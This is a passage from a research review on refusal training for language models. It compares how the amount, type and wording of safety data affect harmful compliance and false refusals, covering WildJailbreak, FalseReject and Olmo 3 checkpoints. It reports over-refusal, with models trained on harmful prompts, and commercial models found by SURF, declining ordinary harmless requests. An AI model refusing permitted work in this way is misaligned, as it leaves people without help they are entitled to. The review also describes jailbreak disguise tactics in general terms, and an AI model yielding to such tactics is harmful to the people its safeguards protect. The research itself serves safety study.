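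Another remedy is to train models to make harmful answers less likely. When the researchers added this to refusal training on the same 100 requests, most attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. However, Llama then refused 30% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 4% after ordinary SFT. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham also penalised harmful answers, but did so instead of teaching refusals. After training on 100 harmful answers in this way, LLaMA 7B gave 5 harmful responses to the 518 prompts, compared with 80 after training on 100 safe responses. The number of examples needed therefore depends on both the training method and the difficulty of the test.

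### Tens of thousands, and of what kind

The largest open experiment on the amount of safety data comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The researchers collected 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real chat logs, such as hiding harm in humour or adding a content warning. They used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, the dataset that later supplied part of Tülu 3's safety data. It has 262,000 prompts with responses, of four types:

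- direct harmful requests, with refusals;
- direct harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers;
- harmful requests disguised by two to seven tactics, with refusals;
- harmless requests that use the same tactics, with helpful answers.

The researchers took their general data from the Tülu 2 mix, the predecessor of the Tülu 3 mix, and used a keyword filter to remove every example that contained a refusal. Some of the removed responses started with a refusal and then complied, which could teach a model to do the same. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 of the remaining examples, both with and without added safety data.

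Removing the refusals also gives a fairly direct test of instruction tuning without refusal examples. The model's unsafe rate on HarmBench rose from 20.8% to 59.1%, so the refusals scattered through general data had been preventing many unsafe responses. But the model still refused 79.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, only slightly less than the 83.0% with the original mix. The keyword filter probably missed some refusals, and different judges scored the two tests, but refusals of XSTest's short, simple prompts evidently depended much less on explicit examples than HarmBench results did.

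The researchers halved the general data to 150,000 examples and varied the amount of safety data they added. Adding only 2,000 WildJailbreak items, or 1.3% of the mix, made the model much safer. But they needed up to 60,000, or 29%, to get above 95% on a combined score that rewards both withholding harmful help and answering harmless requests. Both results fit the earlier finding that a few hundred examples have a large effect, since most of the additional data was for handling disguised requests and keeping false refusals low.

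The comparison of data types explains more than the amounts do.

| Safety data added to the mix without refusals | HarmBench, harmful help | Disguised harmful requests, harmful help | Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, harmful help | Disguised harmless requests, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
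| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Tens of thousands of examples of one kind of request, direct or disguised, did not make up for having none of the other. The model trained only on direct requests was the best at refusing them but still complied with most disguised ones. Training only on disguised requests left a smaller gap, with an unsafe rate of 20.8% on the direct requests in HarmBench.

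The near-perfect results on disguised requests overstate how well the model resists attacks, because those test prompts came from the same procedure as the training data. The model still gave harmful help with 14.0% of the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, which came from elsewhere and are a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

The form of a request can matter even when the request isn't disguised. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on their original questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions. The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions. An even mix of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. The number of examples is therefore of little use in predicting how well a model will refuse unless one also knows how varied they are.

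### What harder examples cost

If disguised requests are the difficult part, a developer might concentrate on the ones that a model gets wrong. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did this with two finished chat models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts and had three classifiers vote on whether each response was harmful. The difficulty of a prompt $p$ is the share of harmful responses:

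$$\mathrm{hr}(p) = \frac{\text{number of responses to } p \text{ judged harmful}}{64}$$

The 8B model never gave a harmful response to 2,607 of the prompts, always gave one to 5, and sometimes gave one to the other 2,388. The researchers fine-tuned it on the harder half of those 2,388, pairing each of the 1,194 prompts with one of the model's own safe responses. They then repeated the training with an equal number of disguised harmless prompts mixed in.

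| Model and added training | Disguised harmful requests, harmful help | Disguised harmless requests, refused | Plain harmless requests, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hard harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, hard harmful and disguised harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 3B, none | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hard harmful prompts | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
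| 3B, hard harmful and disguised harmless prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

About 1,200 examples were enough to make the 8B model refuse most harmless requests that used role-play or a hypothetical framing. On a second test set of disguised harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 20.2% to 80.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals on the two sets by only 8 to 10 points, so the harmful prompts caused most of the increase. The smaller model became safer still, but refused even more harmless requests.

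The difficulty of the prompts had little effect on its own. A random half of the 2,388 prompts, including many that the 8B model almost always handled well, gave nearly the same result as the hardest half. With the random half, the model gave harmful help on 3.1% of disguised harmful requests and refused 78.6% of disguised harmless ones. The two halves gave clearly different results only after the researchers added the harmless prompts. The hardest half then led to less harmful help than the random half (5.1% against 7.9%) but more false refusals (49.0% against 30.0%). Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader range of harmful prompts teaches the model to make finer distinctions.

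Lu, Sinha and Varakantham conclude from their experiments that refusal examples aren't the cause of false refusals. Two of their methods used no refusals at all and only penalised harmful answers. As training made these models safer, they also began to refuse harmless prompts in XSTest, about as often as equally safe models trained on refusals. A more cautious reading is that any training that pushes a model away from harmful answers will also push it away from harmless answers that look similar, unless something in the data distinguishes the two.

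### Contrastive examples

Contrastive examples are the usual way to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. In the WildJailbreak experiment, the model trained only on harmful requests refused 54.4% of the disguised harmless ones, while the model trained on all four types refused 1.6%. However, harmful help on disguised requests rose from 0.2% to 1.7%. On the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, the model trained with harmless examples gave harmful help less often (14.0% against 36.7%), though its safety set was probably also larger.

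Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a dataset for this purpose. One language model wrote requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and a second tried to tell whether they were unsafe. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of several other models refused it. The dataset's responses explain which readings of the request are safe and which aren't, help with the safe ones, and never refuse outright.

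They fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, either alone or with 1,300 examples from FalseReject, which then made up 9.8% of the training data. The general examples came from either the Tülu 3 mix or OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning. A random sample of 12,000 from the Tülu 3 mix would include about 1,400 safety examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first two columns count refusals and partial answers that withhold anything harmful, and the last two count full answers and partial answers of the same kind.

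| Fine-tuning data | AdvBench, safe responses | SORRY-Bench, safe responses | OR-Bench, harmless requests helped | FalseReject test, harmless requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 sample | 100% | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Tülu 3 sample + FalseReject | 100% | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| OpenThoughts sample | 17.1% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| OpenThoughts sample + FalseReject | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

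With Tülu 3 data, the contrastive examples greatly reduced false refusals without making the model less safe. The improvement was largest on FalseReject's own test, but it carried over to OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, where the model gained 20 points.

The OpenThoughts rows are more surprising. Adding 1,300 answers to harmless requests raised the share of safe responses on AdvBench from 17.1% to 100%, even though none of the added answers refused outright. This probably happened because the answers discuss how a request could be dangerous and withhold that part, and a model can do the same with a harmful request. These figures don't show how often the model refused, since a safe partial answer also counts, but they show that a model can learn to be harmless from examples that aren't refusals.

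Adding contrastive examples does not always improve the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham added 3,335 harmless requests that contained words from their harmful ones, and paired them with answers from another language model. LLaMA 7B was less safe with these examples than without them, and when the researchers increased the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model sometimes replied in languages other than English. They used more than three contrastive examples for every harmful one, whereas the main WildJailbreak mix had equal numbers, but their training method was also different, so the ratio may not be the reason.

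### Languages as a test of coverage

A developer who has enough refusal examples in English may still have too few in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3.1 the HarmBench requests in English and in translations into 59 other languages. The rate of unsafe responses was zero in English and averaged 13.7% for the translations.

One way to produce safety data in many languages is to remove the dangerous words from harmful prompts, translate the resulting templates and fill the gaps again. Filling the gaps with harmful words produces prompts the model should refuse, while harmless words produce contrastive examples with nearly the same sentence structure. This method turned 2,000 English prompts into training data in 44 languages.

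In the final SFT mix, refusals had a weight of 10.5%, harmless prompts from the safety data 16.0%, and general instructions 73.5%. The harmless prompts included 25,000 short requests starting with words like "Write" or "Explain". The researchers added these because nearly all the other short requests in the safety data were paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse requests just because they were short.

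After SFT and a round of DPO on this data, the models were also much safer in languages that the training data did not include.

| Chat model | Unsafe rate, 43 trained languages: before → after | Unsafe rate, 16 other languages: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

So a model doesn't need refusal examples in every language. But the examples covered many languages, 43 besides English, and the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. It also didn't vary the number of examples. The effect was weaker in some languages without refusal examples, such as Zulu and Hausa, where Apertus still gave harmful help with 9.7% and 6.9% of requests.

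### Why the percentages don't transfer

The same share of safety data can have very different effects. In Bianchi and colleagues' largest mix, 9.1% of the examples were safety data, and the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of the harmless test prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the same share, 100 refusals among 1,100 examples, but the false refusal rate on XSTest was only about 5%. The models Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained saw one-twentieth as many refusals and had already been through a developer's full post-training. The test sets also differed, as Bianchi and colleagues used 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest.

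Very different shares of safety data can have similar effects. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the Apertus 8B base model once on the full mix, in which safety data had a weight of 26.5%, and once on the safety data alone.

| Apertus 8B base model after SFT | Safety data 26.5% | Safety data 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, HarmBench prompts outside English | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| False refusals, matching harmless prompts outside English | 13.5% | 12.5% |
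| False refusals, harmless cybersecurity requests | 4.6% | 38.7% |
| Following exact instructions | 67.8 | 46.8 |

Nearly quadrupling the safety data's share of the training data changed almost nothing on prompts like those in the safety data. The balance of refusals and helpful answers within the safety data seems to matter more here, and it was the same in both runs. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned without general data, but they used only harmful prompts, and false refusals rose sharply. General data still helped the Apertus model, which refused many more cybersecurity requests without it, perhaps because the safety data had too few harmless examples on that subject.

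The starting model matters too. When Neuwinger and colleagues applied the same SFT mix to three chat models, false refusals on the harmless HarmBench templates outside English rose from 10.3% to 13.4% in Apertus 8B, from 4.5% to 14.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.7% to 28.4% in Olmo 3 7B. In English, Olmo's rate stayed at 10.3%. Many of the new false refusals were partial or hedged, and human raters confirmed only 65% of the prompts they checked as harmless, so the true rates are probably lower, but the differences between the models are still large.

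Even the percentage of refusals can mean different things. Papers usually count examples, but the SFT loss adds up over response tokens, and refusals are often short. If 500 refusals average 40 tokens and 20,000 helpful answers average 200, the refusals are 2.4% of the examples but only 0.5% of the tokens the model learns to produce. Some recipes also repeat part of the data. Neuwinger and colleagues' plain harmful requests made up 0.9% of the examples but had a weight of 2.5% in training. Bianchi and colleagues went through their data four times, while Gupta and colleagues made a single pass.

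How the responses are written still matters with more data. *Refuse without Refusal* increased the safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples, and at every size a model trained on explanations alone had fewer false refusals than one trained on refusal statements.

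## What a refusal example teaches

A refusal example could teach a model to recognise harmful requests, to decline them, or to word its refusals in a particular way. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches all three at once. Researchers can study these effects separately by removing part of the example, such as the request or the apology, and training again.

### Training on responses without requests

An and colleagues trained a model on responses without the requests that prompted them. In this method, called response tuning, each training example contains only the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the response. The loss is the same as in ordinary SFT. At test time, the model receives a request in the usual chat format.

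Response tuning works surprisingly well for ordinary requests. Human raters found 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers acceptable after response tuning on Alpaca, compared with 99% after training on full instruction-response pairs and about 5% with no tuning. The model must have learned during pretraining to connect requests with suitable answers.

To test whether the same is true of refusals, An and colleagues added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data to 1,000 examples from an instruction dataset. They trained four base models both on the responses alone and on the full instruction-response pairs. The table shows some of the results with 500 refusals. Refusal rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and false refusals are measured on XSTest's harmless prompts.

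| Base model, general data | Refusal rate, responses only | Refusal rate, full pairs | False refusals, responses only | False refusals, full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIMA | 85% | 77% | 29% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B, LIMA | 72% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
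| Mistral 7B, LIMA | 41% | 69% | 4% | 9% |

In the first three rows, models that never saw a harmful request during fine-tuning refused nearly as often as models trained on pairs, or more often. In the other rows, they refused much less often. But even Mistral, despite its low rates, distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. With LIMA, it refused 41% of XSTest's harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones that resemble them. A third of its training responses were refusals, so if it had learned only how common refusals are, it would have refused about a third of both kinds. The fine-tuning data contained no requests from which to learn the distinction, so the model had probably acquired most of it in pretraining.

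Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of how this could work. For a request $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{P(\text{help}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{help})}\times\frac{P(x\mid \text{refuse})}{P(x\mid \text{help})}$$

Response tuning changes the first ratio on the right, which is how common refusals are overall compared with other responses. The second ratio is how many times as likely the request is to come before a refusal as before a helpful answer, and it has to come from pretraining. With 500 refusals and 1,000 other responses, the first ratio is 0.5. Suppose that, judging by the pretraining text, the second ratio is 20 for a request for burglary instructions. The odds of refusing are then 10 to 1, or 91%. For a harmless request with a second ratio of 0.5, the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%.

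The refusals supplied some information about harm because they gave reasons. One declines to help with violence towards animals and says that all creatures deserve respect. A model could learn from such responses which subjects to avoid, and use its pretraining only to recognize requests about those subjects. Training on refusals without reasons would test this, but An and colleagues used only refusals with reasons.

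Models also learn to refuse from much less data when trained on full pairs. With 100 refusals added to Alpaca responses, Llama refused 82% of harmful requests after training on pairs and 46% after training on responses alone. An and colleagues suggest that this gap shrinks as models grow. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, it shrank from 45 points to 4 with Alpaca but grew from 10 points to 28 with Dolly, a third instruction dataset.

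#### The same test without training

An and colleagues repeated the experiment without changing any weights. They started from a published prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant by showing it four example exchanges, one of them a refusal. When they removed the four requests and kept the responses, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B changed little on 1,000 test requests, some of them unsafe.

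Any ability to spot unsafe requests was therefore already in the base models. It is less clear why they declined those requests, because both versions of the prompt also included instructions to avoid harmful content and permission to reject some topics. The refusal example may have added little to those instructions.

### Taking out the apology

A typical safety response opens with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and continues with a rationale that explains the harm. *Refuse without Refusal* tested these parts separately and together. The researchers took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, kept the requests, and used a language model to rewrite the responses in three versions, with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. They then fine-tuned base models on each version together with the same 1,024 general examples.

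The table shows how often two of the models complied with requests. For harmless requests, the judge counted partial or evasive help as a refusal, which is a stricter standard than most.

| Safety responses used in training | Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest harmless | Mistral 7B, AdvBench | Mistral 7B, XSTest harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 2% | 39% | 1% | 49% |
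| Statement only | 3% | 48% | 5% | 56% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 71% | 4% | 75% |
| Rationale in general terms | 3% | 66% | 4% | 69% |
| Rationale that names the request | 4% | 80% | 6% | 83% |

A model can evidently learn to decline requests without being taught to apologise. When trained without the stock statement, Llama answered far more harmless requests and still declined nearly all the harmful ones. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for any problems with the home.

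The wording of the rationale also mattered. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than "this kind of behavior is illegal", presumably because it connects the refusal to the user's request.

Llama did slightly worse on MaliciousInstruct, another set of direct harmful requests, where its compliance rose from 2% with both parts to 6% with the rationale only. On four harder test sets, which included jailbreaks, the rationale-only models were about as safe as those trained on both parts. The rationale also helps the model refuse harmful requests, since the statement-only models were the least safe on these sets, with average compliance of 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral, compared with 20% and 15% for the rationale-only models.

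#### Why a stock opening causes false refusals

Moving the statement from the beginning of the response to the middle raised Llama's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 39% to 58%, and moving it to the end raised compliance to 60%.

More surprisingly, an opening can lower compliance even if it doesn't express a refusal. When the researchers replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", compliance was still only 44%. With fifteen different refusal statements, ranging from formal to sympathetic, compliance was 55%, higher than with one fixed statement but well below the 71% without any.

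A likely explanation is that a fixed opening gives the model a shortcut. If every safety response begins the same way and ordinary answers don't, the model can reduce its loss by learning which requests call for that opening. In training, crude cues such as the word "shoot" are often enough to predict it, but they fail when someone asks where to shoot a photo. A rationale about counterfeiting is harder to predict from a single alarming word.

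To test this idea, the researchers added the apology only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a chosen word, and used rationales for the rest. Choosing "shoot" lowered compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72%, but hardly changed compliance with harmless requests about drugs, killing and stealing. Choosing "steal" lowered compliance with harmless "steal" requests from 64% to 52%. The evidence for the other words is weaker. The drop for "kill" was three responses out of 50, and compliance with harmless "money" requests fell whichever word the researchers chose.

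They also blanked out one word of a request at a time and measured how much each model's uncertainty about its first token changed. For 79 harmless XSTest prompts, they judged that the rationale-only model responded mainly to meaningful words in 78. The model trained on both parts did so in 7 and responded mainly to risky words in 48. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the first token nearly determines whether a model with a stock apology will refuse, but is a much weaker guide to what a rationale-only model will do.

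Rationales also had an advantage when the researchers put the safety examples in a prompt instead of training on them. Llama complied with 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the examples contained only rationales and with 52% when they contained both parts. It complied with 6% and 4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts, respectively.

### Refusal triggers

A model can also learn to refuse because of harmless parts of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts refusal triggers. One of the paper's training requests is for a way to break into an office filing cabinet and steal confidential documents. Breaking in and stealing are harmful, but the request also mentions an office, a cabinet and documents. Training on a refusal makes the model more likely to refuse after the whole request, and a single example can't show which words matter.

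To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request so that only its harmless content remained. The example became a question about how to get documents out of the cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it, and then produced versions less and less like the original. The most distant version is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

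They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had modified to answer almost anything. Their loss combines harmful requests $x_h$, paired with refusals $y_r$, and harmless requests $x_b$, paired with helpful answers $y_a$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\sum_{D_h}\ell(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{D_b}\ell(x_b, y_a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary SFT loss on one example, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the refusals. The table shows how often the model refused the rewritten requests, all of which are harmless.

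| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | Both kinds of data ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Most details removed | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The results for $\alpha = 1$ are weak evidence, since a model trained only to refuse may refuse anything. The last column is better evidence because that model had also trained on helpful answers. It refused less often as the requests became less similar to the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues also found that the ordinary user requests a model refused produced internal activations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

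#### Matched harmless examples

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose training on the triggers, paired with helpful answers. They make these contrastive examples from the requests the model is learning to refuse. They compared 248 of them with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, using the same refusals in both runs.

| Test | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and matched examples |
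|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench, hardest harmless requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SORRY-Bench, unsafe rate | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Matched examples remove a shortcut that general examples allow. If a request about a filing cabinet that involves stealing gets a refusal and another request about a filing cabinet gets a helpful answer, the word "cabinet" no longer predicts which response is right, and the model has to rely on whether the request involves stealing. Most Alpaca requests don't mention offices or locked cabinets, so a model can answer all of them correctly and still refuse harmless requests because they contain those words.

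However, this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of matching, because the Alpaca run is a strange baseline. After training on 22,000 harmless examples, the model refused 96% of school maths problems. Bianchi and colleagues' models had no such collapse in general ability with a similar amount of Alpaca data.

A better test replaced the matched examples with the less similar rewrites. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% when the rewrites had lost one element, and to 60.3% when they had lost most details, so a close match seems to matter a great deal. However, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was also higher with the closest examples, at 8.0% compared with about 4% for the others. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some of those "unsafe" responses may have been refusals worded differently.

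### Chunky post-training

Models can also learn shortcuts at the level of whole datasets. Developers assemble post-training data from many collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that models attach these behaviours to incidental features of the collections, such as a format or a frequent word. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's SFT data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. When a question uses similarly elaborate language, Tülu 3 sometimes answers with code that the user didn't ask for.

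Refusals can go wrong in the same way. Tülu 3 refuses various harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues searched its training data and found several examples in which the response declines to give technical details of that phone. The examples were apparently meant to teach caution about confidential information, but the model seems to have learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13. The researchers didn't retrain the model without those examples, so the link is plausible but unproven.

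Murray and colleagues ran data ablations on a related behaviour. About 250 of the examples in CoCoNot, one of Tülu 3's safety sets, correct a false belief about who invented something, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to object to true statements in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained models with different numbers of these corrections and of examples that accept true statements about inventions. The error became less common when they removed corrections or added examples of acceptance, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced the error, so examples in other formats had contributed to it.

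Wording is even easier to trace. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that ends 93% of the matching training examples. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data, the resulting model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. A model could learn a stock apology from refusal examples in the same way.

#### Finding such failures in commercial models

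Murray and colleagues also built a search tool called SURF to look for misplaced behaviours in models whose training data is secret. It starts from a list of short descriptions, such as "the query is about cars". A language model writes prompts that each fit up to five of them, and a judge scores the target model's responses for a chosen fault, such as refusing a harmless request. Descriptions behind high-scoring prompts then get more weight in the next round:

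$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of descriptions used to write it. The sum covers the highest-scoring prompts so far.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, all 75 prompts that SURF selected led to unwarranted refusals. The share was 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts came from a deliberate search, so these figures don't measure how often users meet such refusals. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to write routine code for buying vouchers, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and payments. Refusal examples about fraud could explain that, but outsiders can't check.

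Larger models have the problem too. Murray and colleagues found several learned quirks, including very short answers in Malay, in the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same SFT data. They didn't repeat the comparison for refusals.

### "I won't" and "I don't know"

CoCoNot also contains requests that a model can't fulfil, so training on it teaches the model to admit its limits as well as to decline harmful requests. Whether learning one of these behaviours interferes with the other depends partly on whether the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both.

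*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar requests. In one set, the user first asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which doesn't exist, and then for a neighbour's number, which is private. In the matching harmless requests, the user asks for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The researchers kept only the sets for which all six of their chat models refused the first two requests and answered the other two.

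For each kind of refusal, they computed a refusal direction from the refused requests and their answerable counterparts. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, so the directions overlap heavily but are not identical.

The overlap was stronger in one direction than the other. A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their harmless counterparts classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge requests correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge requests got only 58% to 63% of the safety requests right, where guessing would give 50%. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

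Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the final layers, the shared part of the two directions favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between them separated words such as "legal" and "privacy" from words about what information is available. Adding either direction to a model's activations made it refuse more harmless requests, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2. These results agree with Joad and colleagues' finding that removing a safety direction stopped only some refusals based on inability.

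The way the requests were matched may inflate the overlap. Each knowledge request keeps the action of its unsafe partner and changes only the target, and the topics include stalking, forgery and malware. The model may still process a request to do something suspicious to a fictional target as unsafe. That could also explain why the safety classifier worked better on knowledge requests than the knowledge classifier did on unsafe ones.

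#### What the order of training changed

To get models that refused for both reasons, Son and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on questions beyond their knowledge and on FalseReject, the safety dataset of contrastive examples. They tried each dataset alone, both orders and a shuffled mixture. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Further training | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
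|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 19.8% | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 8.7% | 65.5 | 42.3 |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 19.2% | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 12.0% | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 8.3% | 46.6 | 35.3 |
| Both mixed together | 16.0% | 14.2% | 55.4 | 52.3 |

Every version refused at least 97% of XSTest's harmful prompts, so they differed mainly in false refusals and general ability. Training on knowledge first and safety second gave the best balance. The reverse order produced a model that refused three-quarters of the harmless prompts and did much worse at maths.

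Son and colleagues' results point to knowledge training as the cause of the added false refusals, although the researchers themselves suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general when it comes first. Knowledge training alone more than doubled false refusals, while safety training alone halved them. Learning to say "I don't know" apparently made Llama more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and FalseReject's helpful answers corrected this if they came later or in the same mix. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, falsely refusing 18.2% of the time when safety came last and 65.8% when knowledge did. Gemma 2 9B also did better with safety last, at 32.4% compared with 84.2%, but it had started at 82.8%, so putting knowledge last left its false refusals almost unchanged.

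The order of training had much less effect on the internal overlap. The classifiers gave similar results in the original chat models and after fine-tuning in either order, so the shared component was there before this fine-tuning. Because developers had already post-trained all of these models, the experiment can't show whether that component came from pretraining or from earlier refusal examples.

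## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning add or remove

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning could add refusals or weaken the ones a model learned during SFT. Olmo 3 is a good model for studying this because the data and checkpoints from every stage are public.

### Safety data in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has two main branches, each with its own SFT, DPO and RL. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Ettinger and colleagues took the safety prompts for both branches from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, the same three datasets used for Tülu 3.

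| Stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT (7B) | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Think RL | no safety category | 104,869 | unknown |
| Instruct SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Instruct RL | no safety category | 171,950 | unknown |

The RL data may still contain some safety prompts. Its general chat portion includes prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT mix, 7,129 in the Think branch and 18,955 in the Instruct branch. About 12% of the original mix was safety data, so several hundred harmful requests could remain.

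The Think and Instruct branches also overlap. Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so by the end of SFT the Instruct model had trained on both sets of safety examples.

### What changed at each stage

Latif and colleagues tested all twelve released 7B checkpoints on 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, which covers twelve kinds of hazard. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave harmful help.

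| Checkpoint | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Unsafe rates fell by far the most with SFT. They then rose with DPO in both branches, and RL lowered them again except in the Instruct branch on AILuminate.

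The later changes on SORRY-Bench are too small to support strong conclusions. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint a second time with the same settings, its unsafe rate was 3.9%, the same as after RL. The AILuminate result is more convincing because the Instruct model's unsafe rate doubled between SFT and the end of RL, adding about 60 harmful answers, while the repeat SFT run differed from the first by only 0.6 points.

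Even the large drop at SFT doesn't show what the refusal examples did, because the same stage also used two million other examples to train the model to answer as an assistant. The base model was also tested without a chat template. Ettinger and colleagues added and removed safety data in small experiments, but the scores they report for those experiments cover skills such as mathematics and coding, not safety.

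#### Fewer false refusals, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Ettinger and colleagues' own tests give a more mixed picture of DPO. These are their results for the 7B Instruct model, where higher is better:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe responses | 87.7% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks refused | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| Disguised harmful requests refused | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
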